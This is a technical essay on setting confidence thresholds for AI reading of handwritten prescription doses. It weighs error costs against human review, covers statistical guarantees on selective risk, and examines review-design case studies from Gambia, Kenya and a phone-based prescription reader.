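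As in the tests suggested earlier, the prescribers should supply the true strengths, because when readers disagree, a label with only one answer doesn't show their disagreement. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) found that temperatures fitted to single labels were too low to match the spread of human answers in all nine of its tests on images and text. The temperatures that matched the spread better were 1.26 to 3.48 times as high.

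For each test set, the researchers should report ECE, AUROC and the Brier score, along with the Brier score from always predicting the accuracy in the first set. If the model misreads 10% of strengths, each test set would contain about 50 errors, and its accuracy would be known to within about 3 points, which is enough to detect a ten-point change between clinics. Labelling the drug names on the same pages would add little work and would show how far the curve for drug names differs from the one for strengths.

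## Setting the threshold for a dosing field

Even with perfectly calibrated scores, deciding which doses a person should check means weighing the harm of a wrong dose against the time a check takes. Accepting a dose without a check when it has a 98% chance of being right saves a pharmacist perhaps half a minute, but one time in 50 it puts a wrong dose in the record.

### Deriving the threshold from two costs

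Let $p$ be the probability that a reading is right, $C$ the average cost of a wrong value in the record, and $r$ the cost of having a person check the field. If the check is perfect, accepting the reading costs $(1-p)C$ on average and checking it costs $r$. Accepting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C < r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{r}{C}$$

Chow published this rule in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The threshold is then 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the score only has to put each field on the correct side of the threshold.

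Reviewers make mistakes too. If they get a share $e$ of the fields wrong, a review costs $r + eC$, and the rule becomes

$$p > 1 - e - \frac{r}{C}$$

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* derives the same condition in its proposal for testing systems that read bank statements and invoices. Here are three illustrative cases:

| Cost of an error | Reviewer error rate | Accept above |
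|---|---|---|
| 20 reviews | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 reviews | 0 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 reviews | 0.2% | 0.997 |

Worse reviewers lead to a lower threshold because their checks prevent fewer errors. Take 1,000 doses that each have a 99.8% chance of being right, and suppose preventing one error is worth 1,000 reviews. Accepting all the doses unchecked would produce about 2 errors, so preventing them is worth about 2,000 reviews. Perfect reviewers would prevent both with 1,000 reviews, so checking is worthwhile. Reviewers who get 0.2% of doses wrong would also leave about 2 errors, so their 1,000 reviews would bring no benefit.

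$e$ has to be estimated from the fields the system would send to reviewers, which are probably harder to read than average. If reviewers got 5% of those wrong, the threshold in the last row would fall to 0.949. This lower threshold only means that accepting the dose is better than a poor review, and the pharmacy could also improve the review. Cutting $e$ from 5% to 1% would save the equivalent of 40 reviews per field, easily enough to cover a second reader or a call to the prescriber.

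Some reviews also take longer than others. If a glance at the image takes half a minute, but one field in ten also needs a ten-minute phone call, the average review takes a minute and a half. If an error is counted as equivalent to 500 minutes of a pharmacist's time, including the calls lowers the threshold from 0.999 to 0.997. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost of abstaining that can differ for every item, so a system could use a higher $r$ for fields that look likely to need a call.

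### Tenfold errors, units and high-alert drugs

Patient-safety organisations have collected many examples of small marks that greatly change a dose. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation, lists notations that appear in the medication errors reported to it. The table combines examples from ISMP's *List of Error-Prone Abbreviations, Symbols, and Dose Designations* (2024), an older version of that list, and ISMP Canada's *List of Dangerous Abbreviations*.

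| Written | Meaning | Misread as | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4U | 4 units | 40 | 10 times |
| 1.0 mg | 1 mg | 10 mg | 10 times |
| .5 mg | 0.5 mg | 5 mg | 10 times |
| µg | micrograms | mg | 1,000 times |
| ng | nanograms | mg | 1,000,000 times |

Even an unnecessary full stop after "mg" can be misread as a 1. The lists cover mistakes made by people and don't give rates, so they are more useful for estimating $C$ than $p$. But a model could easily make the same mistakes, and a dose written as "4U" might warrant both a lower confidence and a higher $C$.

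The threshold depends on the drug as much as on the notation. ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Community/Ambulatory Care Settings* (2021) lists drugs that are especially likely to cause significant harm when used in error, though ISMP notes that mistakes with them may be no more common than with other drugs. A high-alert drug therefore raises $C$ without necessarily changing $p$, so a confidence score trained only to predict errors need not reflect the greater harm.

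Gliclazide is an oral sulfonylurea, a class of diabetes drugs on the community list, so GPT-4.1 put a high-alert drug in the record when it transcribed ciprofloxacin as gliclazide. The opposite mistake is harder to guard against, because if a model misreads a high-alert drug as a lower-risk one, software that looks up $C$ by drug name will apply a lenient threshold to the dose. When the name is in doubt, it is safer to use the highest $C$ among the plausible names.

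The harm from a dosing error also depends on the patient's age. Children's liquid medicines that need measuring are on the same list. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* warns that a misplaced decimal point can cause a tenfold or greater error, and cites a UK review of 81 incidents between 1993 and 2000 in which at least 29 children died. *Medication Errors in Pediatrics* cites estimates that 14–31% of medication errors in children could cause harm or death. Both figures cover many kinds of medication error, so neither measures the harm from transcription errors alone.

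A rough value of $C$ has three parts: the chance that the error reaches the patient, the chance that it then causes serious harm, and the cost of that harm. Suppose later checks catch half of all wrong doses, 2% of the rest cause serious harm, and preventing one such harm is worth 100,000 reviews. Then

$$C = 0.5 \times 0.02 \times 100{,}000\,r = 1{,}000\,r$$

If later checks catch 95% of the errors, $C$ drops to 100 reviews. Plausible errors do more harm on average because those checks are less likely to catch them. The haloperidol misreading, for example, would pass a drug-list check.

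The cost also depends on what the dose would have been. If $\hat y$ is the model's reading and $y$ is the true value, the expected cost of accepting it is

$$\sum_{y \neq \hat y} P(y)\,C(\hat y, y)$$

Suppose a model reads "25 mg" with 99.5% confidence and assigns the other 0.5% to 2.5 mg. If preventing a tenfold error is worth 1,000 manual reviews, avoiding a 0.5% chance of one is worth 5 reviews, so a person should check the reading. If the 0.5% is on 20 mg instead, and preventing that error is worth only 50 reviews, avoiding the risk is worth a quarter of a review, so a check isn't worthwhile. The confidence score is the same in both cases, so a system would also need the probabilities of the alternatives to distinguish them.

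### Who should set the cost, and whether anyone can

Some people will object that nobody can put a number on the harm of a child's overdose. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) make a milder version of this objection in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that the consequences of a decision are often hard to quantify, and give the example of deciding when a self-driving car should hand control to a person. They fix a maximum error rate instead.

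The objection is right that it is hard to put a sum of money on a wrong dose, but leaving $C$ out of the formula doesn't remove the trade-off. A pharmacy with perfect reviewers that accepts doses above 0.99 is acting as if a wrong dose were worth 100 reviews. It is easier to ask the people involved how many correct doses they would be willing to check to prevent one wrong one. Their answer gives $C/r$ directly, and it needn't be precise. If the experts' answers range from 300 to 3,000, the threshold lies between 0.9967 and 0.9997, and they disagree only about fields with confidence scores in that range.

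Pharmacists and prescribers know which errors later checks would catch, so they should set the costs together with whoever is responsible for medication safety, and preferably with patients. The choice shouldn't be left to the software vendor or the manager who pays for the reviews, because both save money when the threshold is low, while the patient bears most of the harm. Safety bodies already make such judgements without assigning prices. AHRQ PSNet's *ISMP's List of High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) describes how a survey, error reports and expert review led ISMP to add tranexamic acid injections to its hospital list.

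As a compromise, the proposal for financial documents sorts fields into five classes, from cosmetic to safety-critical, and recommends using monetary losses only where there is evidence for them. A field's class depends on how people use its value. A date may matter little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline. Similarly, a dose in a research archive could belong to a lower class than the same dose in a dispensing system.

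The proposal also gives each field a severity weight $w_f$ and combines the errors $e_f$ into a weighted average:

$$L = \frac{\sum_f w_f\,e_f}{\sum_f w_f}$$

However, giving the dose more weight doesn't guarantee that the system with fewer dose errors ranks higher. Suppose the dose has a weight of 5 and four other fields have a weight of 1 each. System A gets the other fields right every time and the dose right 99% of the time, so its weighted accuracy is 99.4%. System B gets the other fields right 98% of the time and the dose right 99.95% of the time, so its weighted accuracy is 99.1%. A ranks higher even though it gets 20 times as many doses wrong.

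*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that any such average can hide a failure in this way. It therefore adds gates, which are separate maximum error rates for each critical type of field. The owners of the process set these limits before seeing the test results, and can also cap the share of documents sent to reviewers. If no threshold satisfies every limit, the system isn't fit to run without full review. The paper contains no experiments, so nobody yet knows how many documents a system could process under such rules. But the logic applies directly to prescriptions, so a pharmacy can use weights to help compare systems but should set a separate limit for dose errors.

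A limit on the error rate, though, applies to the average of all accepted fields, while a threshold that weighs errors against reviews applies to each field, so the two can give different results. Suppose a system accepts 900 doses with an error rate of 0.01% and 100 with an error rate of 0.8%. The average is 0.089%, which meets a limit of 0.1%. But if one error is as bad as 1,000 extra reviews, accepting each of those 100 doses is as bad as 8 extra reviews on average, so a person should check them all. A pharmacy that sets a limit should therefore also check the error rate among fields that score just above its threshold.

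### Why a low ECE says little near 0.999

Chow's rule assumes the probabilities are exact. Suppose the doses with a score of 0.999 are right 99.4% of the time. The calibration gap is only 0.005, but the error rate is 0.6% instead of the permitted 0.1%. If an error is as bad as 1,000 reviews, accepting one of these doses is as bad as 6 reviews on average, so a person should review all of them.

An ECE of 0.03 would be a good result in most of the calibration experiments, but it is 30 times the permitted error. Even an ECE of 0.001 wouldn't be reassuring, because a system could have exactly that ECE with a gap of 0.005 between confidence and accuracy in the highest-scoring fifth of its fields and no gap elsewhere.

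Researchers who study abstention have long recognised this weakness. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls Chow's rule inappropriate when the scores are only estimates. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes earlier work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. For a prescription, that would mean separate thresholds for drug names, strengths and "as needed" instructions.

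A pharmacy can use the scores only to rank the fields, so that it doesn't have to rely on them as probabilities. To test a threshold, it counts the errors among the fields that score above it in a labelled sample, then calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be.

### A guaranteed limit on selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv turned this idea into an algorithm. It takes $m$ labelled items, a maximum error rate $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails:

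1. Sort the items by confidence and pick a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted items, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
3. Find the highest error rate $b$ that is still compatible with so few errors, by solving the equation below.
4. If $b$ is under $r^*$, try a lower threshold to accept more items. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Repeat about $\log_2 m$ times.

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m\rceil}$$

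The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of steps corrects for the extra chances of a lucky result when the algorithm tries several thresholds.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a classifier that got about 6.5% of them wrong. With a limit of 1% and $\delta = 0.001$, the system accepted 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The published bounds look too tight, though. With 31 errors in about 3,900 accepted images, the formula should give a bound of roughly 1.5%, not the reported 0.99%. The test error stayed below the limit, but these figures don't show that the method can guarantee 1% with so few labels.

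### Accepted and wrong, or wrong among the accepted

Selective risk, the error rate among accepted fields, is easy to confuse with the share of all fields that the system both accepts and gets wrong. That share equals coverage times selective risk. Suppose a test has 5,000 handwritten strengths:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among them | Accepted and wrong, share of all 5,000 | Selective risk |
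|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4,000 | 20 | 0.40% | 0.50% |
| 0.95 | 2,500 | 15 | 0.30% | 0.60% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.20% | 1.00% |

The share of all fields that are accepted and wrong cannot rise as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold only removes fields from the accepted group. Selective risk, the share of accepted fields that are wrong, can rise if the higher threshold removes a larger proportion of the correct readings than of the wrong ones. Here half of the errors have scores above 0.99, as might happen with repeated misreadings. The strictest threshold leaves the fewest wrong doses in the records, but an accepted dose is twice as likely to be wrong as at the lowest threshold.

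Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a very simple method for an error rate that only falls. If a sample of $n$ fields contains $k(\tau)$ that are accepted and wrong at threshold $\tau$, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{k(\tau)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit. The added 1 treats the next field as if it were an error. For a limit of 0.4%, the threshold of 0.90 just fails, because 21/5,001 is 0.42%. Of the three thresholds in the table, the method would therefore pick 0.95. That reduces the number of wrong doses in the records but raises the selective risk from 0.5% to 0.6%.

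A system could also meet a limit of 0.1% on this rate by accepting 1% of the fields and getting a tenth of those wrong. The limit controls the total number of wrong doses that nobody checks, but a pharmacist who relies on an accepted dose cares about selective risk. Conformal Risk Control can't guarantee a limit on selective risk directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can miss its limit by almost any amount when the loss can rise as well as fall.

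*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee also holds only on average, across the labelled samples that could have been drawn as well as across new items. A pharmacy with an unlucky sample could get a threshold that is too low and keep using it for months.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) works for selective risk and gives a stronger guarantee. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit, and accepts the threshold only if it rejects that hypothesis. With $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that every threshold it accepts meets the limit.

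Testing several thresholds normally means holding each one to a stricter standard. One way to avoid this is to test them in an order fixed in advance, usually from strictest to most lenient, and stop at the first failure. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and the first threshold accepts 3,000 doses with no errors. If the true error rate were 0.1%, this would happen 4.97% of the time, so the threshold passes. The next accepts 4,000 doses with one error. One error or fewer would occur about 9% of the time at that rate, so this threshold fails and the pharmacy uses the first. Starting with an even stricter threshold that accepted only 500 doses would have ended the search immediately, because 500 doses are too few to pass even with no errors.

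Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the conformal method to selective risk. It picks the lowest threshold at which the observed selective risk meets the limit, but the guaranteed error rate is higher than that limit:

$$\text{selective risk} \le \alpha + \frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

Here $K$ is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one item is removed from the sample. For a dosing field, $K$ could be large. If 1% of the doses near the threshold are wrong and the error limit is 0.1%, removing one error can move the threshold past about 110 more doses. With 5,000 labels, this adds about 4.4 percentage points to the guaranteed error rate. The method may work well for looser limits, but Learn then Test looks like the better choice for doses.

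### Three thousand doses without an error

If a sample of $n$ accepted fields contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. Getting this down to 0.1% takes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

accepted fields, all of them correct. Any errors in the sample increase the number needed:

| Maximum error rate | No errors | One error | Five errors |
|---|---|---|---|
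| 5% | 59 | 93 | 208 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1,049 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 10,500 |

These numbers apply to a single threshold fixed in advance. A pharmacy that tried 100 thresholds and divided the 5% equally among them would need about 7,600 error-free fields at any threshold it approved. If it set separate 0.1% limits for five types of field and wanted 95% confidence in all of them together, it would need about 4,600 error-free fields of each type.

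A system that meets the limit can also fail the test. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, a sample of 3,000 accepted doses has a 78% chance of containing at least one error. A pharmacy that expects a rate like that should plan for a larger sample and a test that allows a few errors.

The formula also assumes errors are independent. Three strengths in the same hurried handwriting on one page provide less evidence than three from different prescribers, so the real requirement is probably higher.

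The labels have to be extremely accurate. If labelers misread 0.2% of the doses, 3,000 labels will contain about 6 mistakes. Most of these will make a correct reading by the model look wrong, and somebody can settle them by asking the prescriber. It is worse when the model makes the same mistake as the labeler, because its reading matches the label and the error goes undetected.

### Good on average, bad for one drug

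All of these guarantees are averages over documents like those in the sample. Suppose a drug accounts for 1% of accepted doses, and the system gets 5% of that drug's doses wrong. These errors add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate, so the system could still meet a 0.1% limit. The same could happen with a prescriber who accounts for 1% of the prescriptions and leaves out the leading zero, as in ".5 mg".

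Setting a separate limit for the drug would solve the problem in principle. But if the drug makes up 1% of accepted doses, the pharmacy would have to collect about 300,000 accepted doses to get 3,000 for that drug. For rare high-alert drugs, having a person check every dose makes more sense than waiting for enough data to support a guarantee.

The guarantee, like a calibration curve, is no longer valid when the documents or the model change. The pharmacy would then have to label new documents and test the threshold again.

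### What local labels could certify for medical images

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, June 2026) measured how much work a system could do without review under such guarantees. It applied Learn then Test to nine confidence scores, using five open vision-language models and three collections of questions about medical images. Its main measure was certified coverage, the share of answers accepted by a threshold that had passed the test.

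The study compared two ways to use the same labels. The first used all of them to set a threshold for an existing score. The second used half to train a new confidence probe on local questions and the other half to set its threshold. The table shows certified coverage for one probe, BICR, with all five models combined and a 20% limit on errors.

| Collection | Labelled questions | Threshold only | New probe and threshold |
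|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (radiology) | 1,000 | 6.8% | 37.6% |
| GMAI-MMBench (many specialties) | 2,500 | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| PATH-VQA (pathology) | 2,500 | 0.0% | 11.4% |

Training a new probe helped a lot when there were enough labels, but could make results worse when there were fewer. With 500 labeled SLAKE questions, using all of them to set a threshold allowed 48.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to be certified, compared with only 5.1% when half were used to train a probe.

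Stricter error limits could rarely be certified. At 10%, splitting the labels evenly certified no answers for the five models combined, although a single model reached 26.9% on SLAKE. At 5%, none of 462 combinations certified any answers. A lack of labels can't fully explain this. Under the single-model procedure, about 170 accepted answers without an error would have been enough to certify 5%, and the larger samples had thousands of questions. No score had a group of answers with few enough errors at the top of its ranking, and a good AUROC or ECE didn't guarantee one. On SLAKE, the score with the lowest calibration error certified 7.6% of answers, while two simple scores based on token probabilities certified 11.5%.

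When Khanmohammadi and colleagues skipped the statistical test and picked the lowest threshold with at most 20% errors in the labelled sample, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases, compared with 1 of 210 for certified thresholds. Treating the five models' answers to one question as independent also produced a false guarantee. It raised BICR's certified coverage on SLAKE from 6.0% to 26.9%, but the error rate on new questions then exceeded the limit. A pharmacy could make the same mistake by treating the fields on a page as independent.

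A side analysis gave more weight to errors on questions where a wrong answer could do more harm. On SLAKE, counting the most harmful errors nine times as heavily as the least harmful ones cut BICR's maximum coverage from 34.6% to 19.9%. Questions with the highest harm rating made up 14.9% of the collection but only 5.3% of the accepted answers. On GMAI-MMBench, the models did better on questions with higher harm ratings, so coverage rose slightly for most scores. Prescriptions may be more like SLAKE, since GPT-4.1 made more errors on complicated dosing instructions than on simple ones. A language model and the researchers assigned the harm ratings, and no clinicians checked them.

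These models got only 40–61% of the questions right on average. A strong model reading neat prescriptions would probably do much better, so its certified coverage could be far higher at a limit of 5% or 10%. But a 0.1% limit is 50 times stricter than the 5% limit at which every score in this study failed, and no one seems to have published an attempt to certify it for handwritten doses.

### Collecting the labels before accepting anything

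A pharmacy could gather the evidence while people still check every field. The system would record which doses it would have accepted, and a pharmacist would read every dose as usual. If the pharmacy handled 200 prescriptions a day with three doses on each, and 60% of the doses scored above the candidate threshold, it would collect 360 usable doses a day and reach 3,000 in about nine days. A longer run would include more prescribers, so the sample would depend less on a few people's handwriting.

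The pharmacist would have to enter each dose before seeing the model's reading, because otherwise a wrong but plausible suggestion could end up in both the record and the answer key. Independent readings still won't reveal every error. In Bloemfontein, two-thirds of the clinicians read 750 mg as 250 mg, so a model that made the same mistake would usually have agreed with them. The pharmacy should therefore confirm a random sample of the accepted doses with the prescribers, including those on which the pharmacist and the model agree.

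## Trials in which people review the uncertain fields

A person has to read the fields that score below a system's confidence threshold. This review saves work only if those fields are few, and it prevents errors only if the reviewer reads them correctly, so the threshold formula includes the reviewer's error rate. Researchers have usually measured the model's performance more carefully than the reviewer's.

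### Vaccination cards in The Gambia

One misread digit on a handwritten vaccination card can produce a date that looks normal. Researchers gave GPT-4o photographs of 335 cards from a 2022 survey of Gambian children aged 12 to 35 months. Each card had 20 entries, 6,700 in all, and three Gambian transcribers supplied the reference transcriptions. After further training, the model got 79% of the entries right. The researchers also tested splitting the material by confidence so that people would need to transcribe only part of it.

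At 79% accuracy, about 1,400 of the 6,700 entries are wrong. Suppose 60% of the entries are in the high-confidence group, and 95% of those are right. That group has 4,020 entries and 201 errors, and the other 2,680 entries contain about 1,200 errors. If people transcribe the second group again and get 2% wrong, about 255 errors remain in total, or 3.8%, and 201 of them are in the unchecked group. If the confidence score were unrelated to accuracy, the unchecked group would contain about 840 errors.

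The researchers also looked at how the errors affected survey results. The effect depends heavily on the type of result. Vaccination coverage is the share of children who have had a vaccine. If the model misses ten children's measles doses and records doses for ten other children who had none, the coverage estimate is still correct, but 20 children's records are wrong. A misread date doesn't affect coverage as long as the record shows a dose.

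Dates matter more for the other two results: whether children got their vaccines on time and whether clinics missed chances to give several at once. If a nurse gave two vaccines on 3 March and the model reads one date as 8 March, the record shows two visits and perhaps a missed opportunity that never happened. These errors are unlikely to cancel out, because a misreading can easily make matching dates differ but will rarely make different dates match.

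A good coverage estimate is weak evidence that a model can fill in doses, because errors in different patients' prescriptions can offset each other in the estimate and still leave individual doses wrong.

GPT-4o is also an old model. Pather and colleagues found that older models did poorly on a difficult handwritten medical form, while the latest Google and OpenAI models reached about 85% on fields with fixed or predefined answers. A newer model would probably beat 79% on the cards, but its confidence scores would still have to show which entries people don't need to check.

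Part of the time saving may come from transcribing photographs in an office rather than from using a model. *A Practical Guide to Pilot Testing Community-Based Vaccination Coverage Surveys* describes a Gambian pilot from September 2022 in which transcribing photographed records in an office took about half as long as transcribing the originals in the field. If a card takes ten minutes in the field and five in the office, and a model cuts the office work to two minutes, the model accounts for three of the eight minutes saved.

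### Newborn records in Kenya

Tuti, Okech and colleagues (2026), in *Using a novel hybrid AI-based paper-to-digital pipeline*, describe a much larger project in eight Kenyan hospitals. They redesigned three newborn-unit forms so that software could find each box. They then trained image classifiers, which are simpler than vision-language models, to read the tick-boxes and short handwritten entries such as weights and test results. At hospitals left out of the training data, the classifiers got 95.7% of the text entries exactly right.

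That figure leaves out the scans that the system couldn't use. Poor quality ruled out 5,004 of 17,074 scans (29%), and 4,200 of those were discharge summaries, for which the hospitals had used carbon copies that even people could barely read. About 80% of the 5,245 discharge summaries failed, compared with about 7% of the other two forms. Sending such faint copies to a reviewer wouldn't help much, but scanning the top copy instead probably would.

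The project also measured human error on the same documents, which is rarely done. Records officers typed the data into a database, then checked their entries using software that laid them over the scanned page. They had made mistakes in 84% of 12,070 documents, typically in two fields. If a form has 40 to 50 fields, that is very roughly 4% of fields. The classifiers' output needed correcting in 33% of a sample of documents, again typically in two fields.

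The comparison favours the classifiers, but it isn't quite fair. The officers were checking their own entries, so an officer who misread a weight the same way twice would not have corrected it. The classifiers learned from the corrected entries, and a mistake the officers missed could have been in both the training data and the answer key.

If the sample is typical, about 47% of all scans were usable and free of errors. Without a confidence score for each field, nobody can tell which scans those are, so a person has to check everything. With two wrong fields in every third document, a reviewer would read about 60 correct fields for each wrong one.

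The time saved is unclear. Tuti and colleagues report a 50% reduction in human time in one place and about 36% in another. The 36% matches the reduction from the 7 minutes a person takes to enter a form to the 4.5 minutes the system takes to extract it. But they describe the 4.5 minutes as automatic extraction, so a person may have worked for much less than that, or may have needed more time afterwards to check the result.

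### The gate in a phone-based prescription reader

*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* describes a system that abstains on whole photographs. A text recogniser reads the page and returns a single confidence score. If the score is below 0.87, the app stops and prompts the user to take another photograph. Otherwise, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters reads each likely prescription line again from the image and extracts the medicines. A set of rules then removes any medicine that the recognised text doesn't support. Each remaining medicine appears on a card, and the user decides whether to turn it into a reminder.

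The developer tested this on 49 photographs of 15 invented prescriptions. He wrote the nine handwritten ones himself. They account for 27 of the photographs and 45 of the 76 medicines, counting a medicine once for each photograph it appears in.

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten medicines found | 20 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| All medicines found | 51 of 76 | 72 of 76 |
| Dosing errors on medicines found | 3 of 51 | 6 of 72 |
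| Unsafe outputs | 0 | 0 |

An output counts as "unsafe" here only if the medicine name on the card matches no medicine on the prescription, such as a clinic's name or a badly garbled word. In an earlier version, the word "Advice", misread as "Aduice", counted as unsafe, although few people would mistake it for a medicine. A card with the right drug and the wrong frequency counts instead as a dosing error, a category that covers only frequency and duration. A card with "warfarin 25 mg" in place of "warfarin 2.5 mg" would count as neither, so a result of zero unsafe outputs doesn't rule out a tenfold overdose.

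The gate removed 21 medicines that the system would otherwise have found, all of them handwritten. Three of the 21 had dosing errors. That seems reasonable if somebody then reads the rejected prescriptions, since seven readings per error prevented is low by the standards of the last section.

But dosing errors were about as common among the handwritten medicines the gate accepted as among those it rejected. At least two of the three dosing errors that passed the gate were on handwritten prescriptions, so the error rate was 10–15% among the 20 accepted handwritten medicines, compared with 14% among the 21 rejected ones. If the rejected medicines needed human review, the accepted ones did too. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but there is no sign that the gate separated good dosing instructions from bad ones.

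One likely reason is that the confidence score comes from the first recogniser, while the medicines now come from the second reading. Before the developer added the second reading, the gate reduced unsafe outputs on handwriting from five to two, but it also cut the number of medicines found from 24 to 12. With the second reading, there were no unsafe outputs left for the gate to remove.

The developer kept the gate in case garbled text turned into wrong medicines, and the test can't show that he was wrong to keep it. Even if the 15 prescriptions were a random sample, finding no unsafe outputs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 18% of prescriptions. But the prescriptions all came from his own templates, and he made several design choices after seeing the results. Other people's handwriting might well produce the garbled names the gate is meant to stop.

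A better gate would check the prescription lines. The developer tested a simple rule on saved data from the older version, accepting a photograph if the software could find at least one prescription line. The share of photographs accepted fell only slightly, from 73% to 69%. Among those accepted, the share with an unreadable drug name fell from 42% to 21%. The rule rejected no photographs with readable names, while the old gate had rejected 22% of them. There were so few prescriptions that both improvements could be due to chance.

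When the system rejects an image, a second photograph may fix blur or a bad angle, but it won't fix the handwriting, so a user with a messy prescription could take several pictures and have them all rejected. In a pharmacy, the rejected image should go straight to a person.

### Corrections that hide the doubt

The reader also shows how an automatic check can make a dosing field worse. One of its rules replaced the model's frequency and duration with numbers found within 50 characters of the drug name. On one sheet, the search reached the next line, where metformin was listed as twice a day, and the rule changed atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, from once to twice a day. Across three older versions of the system, this rule caused 7 of the 8 dosing errors on correctly named medicines. In the new version, restricting the search to the drug's own line cut dosing errors from 12 to 3 with the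 gate in place.

The original rule had a sensible purpose and repaired some fields, but it settled disagreements without flagging them. When the model outputs "once" and a rule finds "twice", the disagreement is a reason for doubt, and a person should see it. After the software overwrites the field, the reviewer sees an ordinary dose and no sign of the other reading.

### When the reviewer sees the model's answer

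In the most common design, a person sees the model's reading next to the image and confirms or corrects it. This is fast, but it changes the task from reading to comparing. A pharmacist who sees "25 mg" on the screen may take a faint decimal point for a speck on the paper. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's suggestion automation bias.

Neither the Kenyan project nor the phone reader measured how often people accept a wrong value, which determines how useful a review is. If a pharmacy pays for checks of 1,000 doses and the model has misread 50 of them, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors leaves 5, while one who catches 60% leaves 20.

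*Comparative evaluation of handwriting recognition by large language models* found that models tend to do worse on lists that people find hard to read, so a good confidence score will mostly send reviewers difficult handwriting. Reviewers may be especially tempted to accept a plausible suggestion for these fields, because they have no clear reading of their own to compare it with.

Showing the confidence score could help reviewers see where to slow down, but it could also lead them to miss errors. A model that consistently misses a decimal point may give the wrong dose a score of 0.99, and a reviewer who sees "99%" has one more reason not to look closely. A pharmacy would have to test the display with its own model and staff to find out whether it helps reviewers catch more errors than it causes them to miss.

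Showing two competing readings, such as "2.5 mg or 25 mg?", seems safer than showing one reading with a percentage, because the reviewer can see what to look for and isn't given a default. *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* describes a similar method on historical documents. The main transcription had 139 errors in 10,060 words, not counting capitals and punctuation. Comparing it with transcriptions by two other models gave 374 differences, and a person checked only those places against the page. Those places made up about 4% of the text and included 106 of the errors, or 76%.

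About 28% of the differences were errors, compared with roughly one field in 60 on the Kenyan forms, and the higher rate is useful for keeping a reviewer interested. But this reviewer never saw 33 other errors, because they were in places with no difference to check. The places checked could have included a misspelled surname or a missing "the", so the 76% doesn't carry over to doses either.

### What happens when the system flags too much

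Flagging more fields should lower the risk, assuming people check the 300th field as carefully as the 30th. For example, a pharmacy might transcribe 600 doses a day, 30 of them wrong, and have half an hour for checks.

| | Cautious flagging | Heavy flagging |
|---|---|---|
| Doses flagged | 60 | 300 |
| Wrong doses among them | 20 | 27 |
| Time for each check | 30 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 95% | 70% |
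| Errors caught | 19 | 19 |

The catch rates are invented, but the problem is real. Heavy flagging covers seven more errors, but the reviewer catches no more in total because they have a fifth of the time for each dose. It also makes flags less informative. Only 9% of the flagged doses in the second column are wrong, compared with a third in the first, so the reviewer learns that flags are usually false alarms.

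A pharmacy can avoid this by adding staff time whenever it raises the threshold. If it can't add time, it should use what it has on the fields where an error would do the most harm, and it shouldn't record the rest as checked.

### Comparing the review designs

Hiding the model's reading removes the temptation to agree with it. The pharmacist types the dose from the image, and only then does the software compare the two. The comparison matters as much as the hiding. Take 1,000 flagged doses, 100 of which the model has misread:

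- With the value shown, suppose the pharmacist corrects 80 of the wrong doses and leaves the right ones alone. Twenty errors remain.
- With the value hidden, suppose the pharmacist misreads 30 of the doses that the model got right and 20 of those it got wrong. If the pharmacy simply uses the pharmacist's reading, 50 errors remain, which is worse.
- If the software compares the readings and the pharmacist has made the same mistake as the model on 10 doses, it finds 120 disagreements. When somebody settles those correctly, 10 errors remain.

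The last design leaves half as many errors as the first but requires 1,000 typed doses and 120 further readings. That extra work seems justified for a warfarin strength, but plainly not for the clinic's address.

A second person can read the documents in place of the model. *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977* used two independent rounds of transcription, the first by five people and the second by two others. The spreadsheet also warned them about values outside a permitted range, such as 0 to 100 for age. This check would catch an age of 400 but miss a 40 entered as 4.

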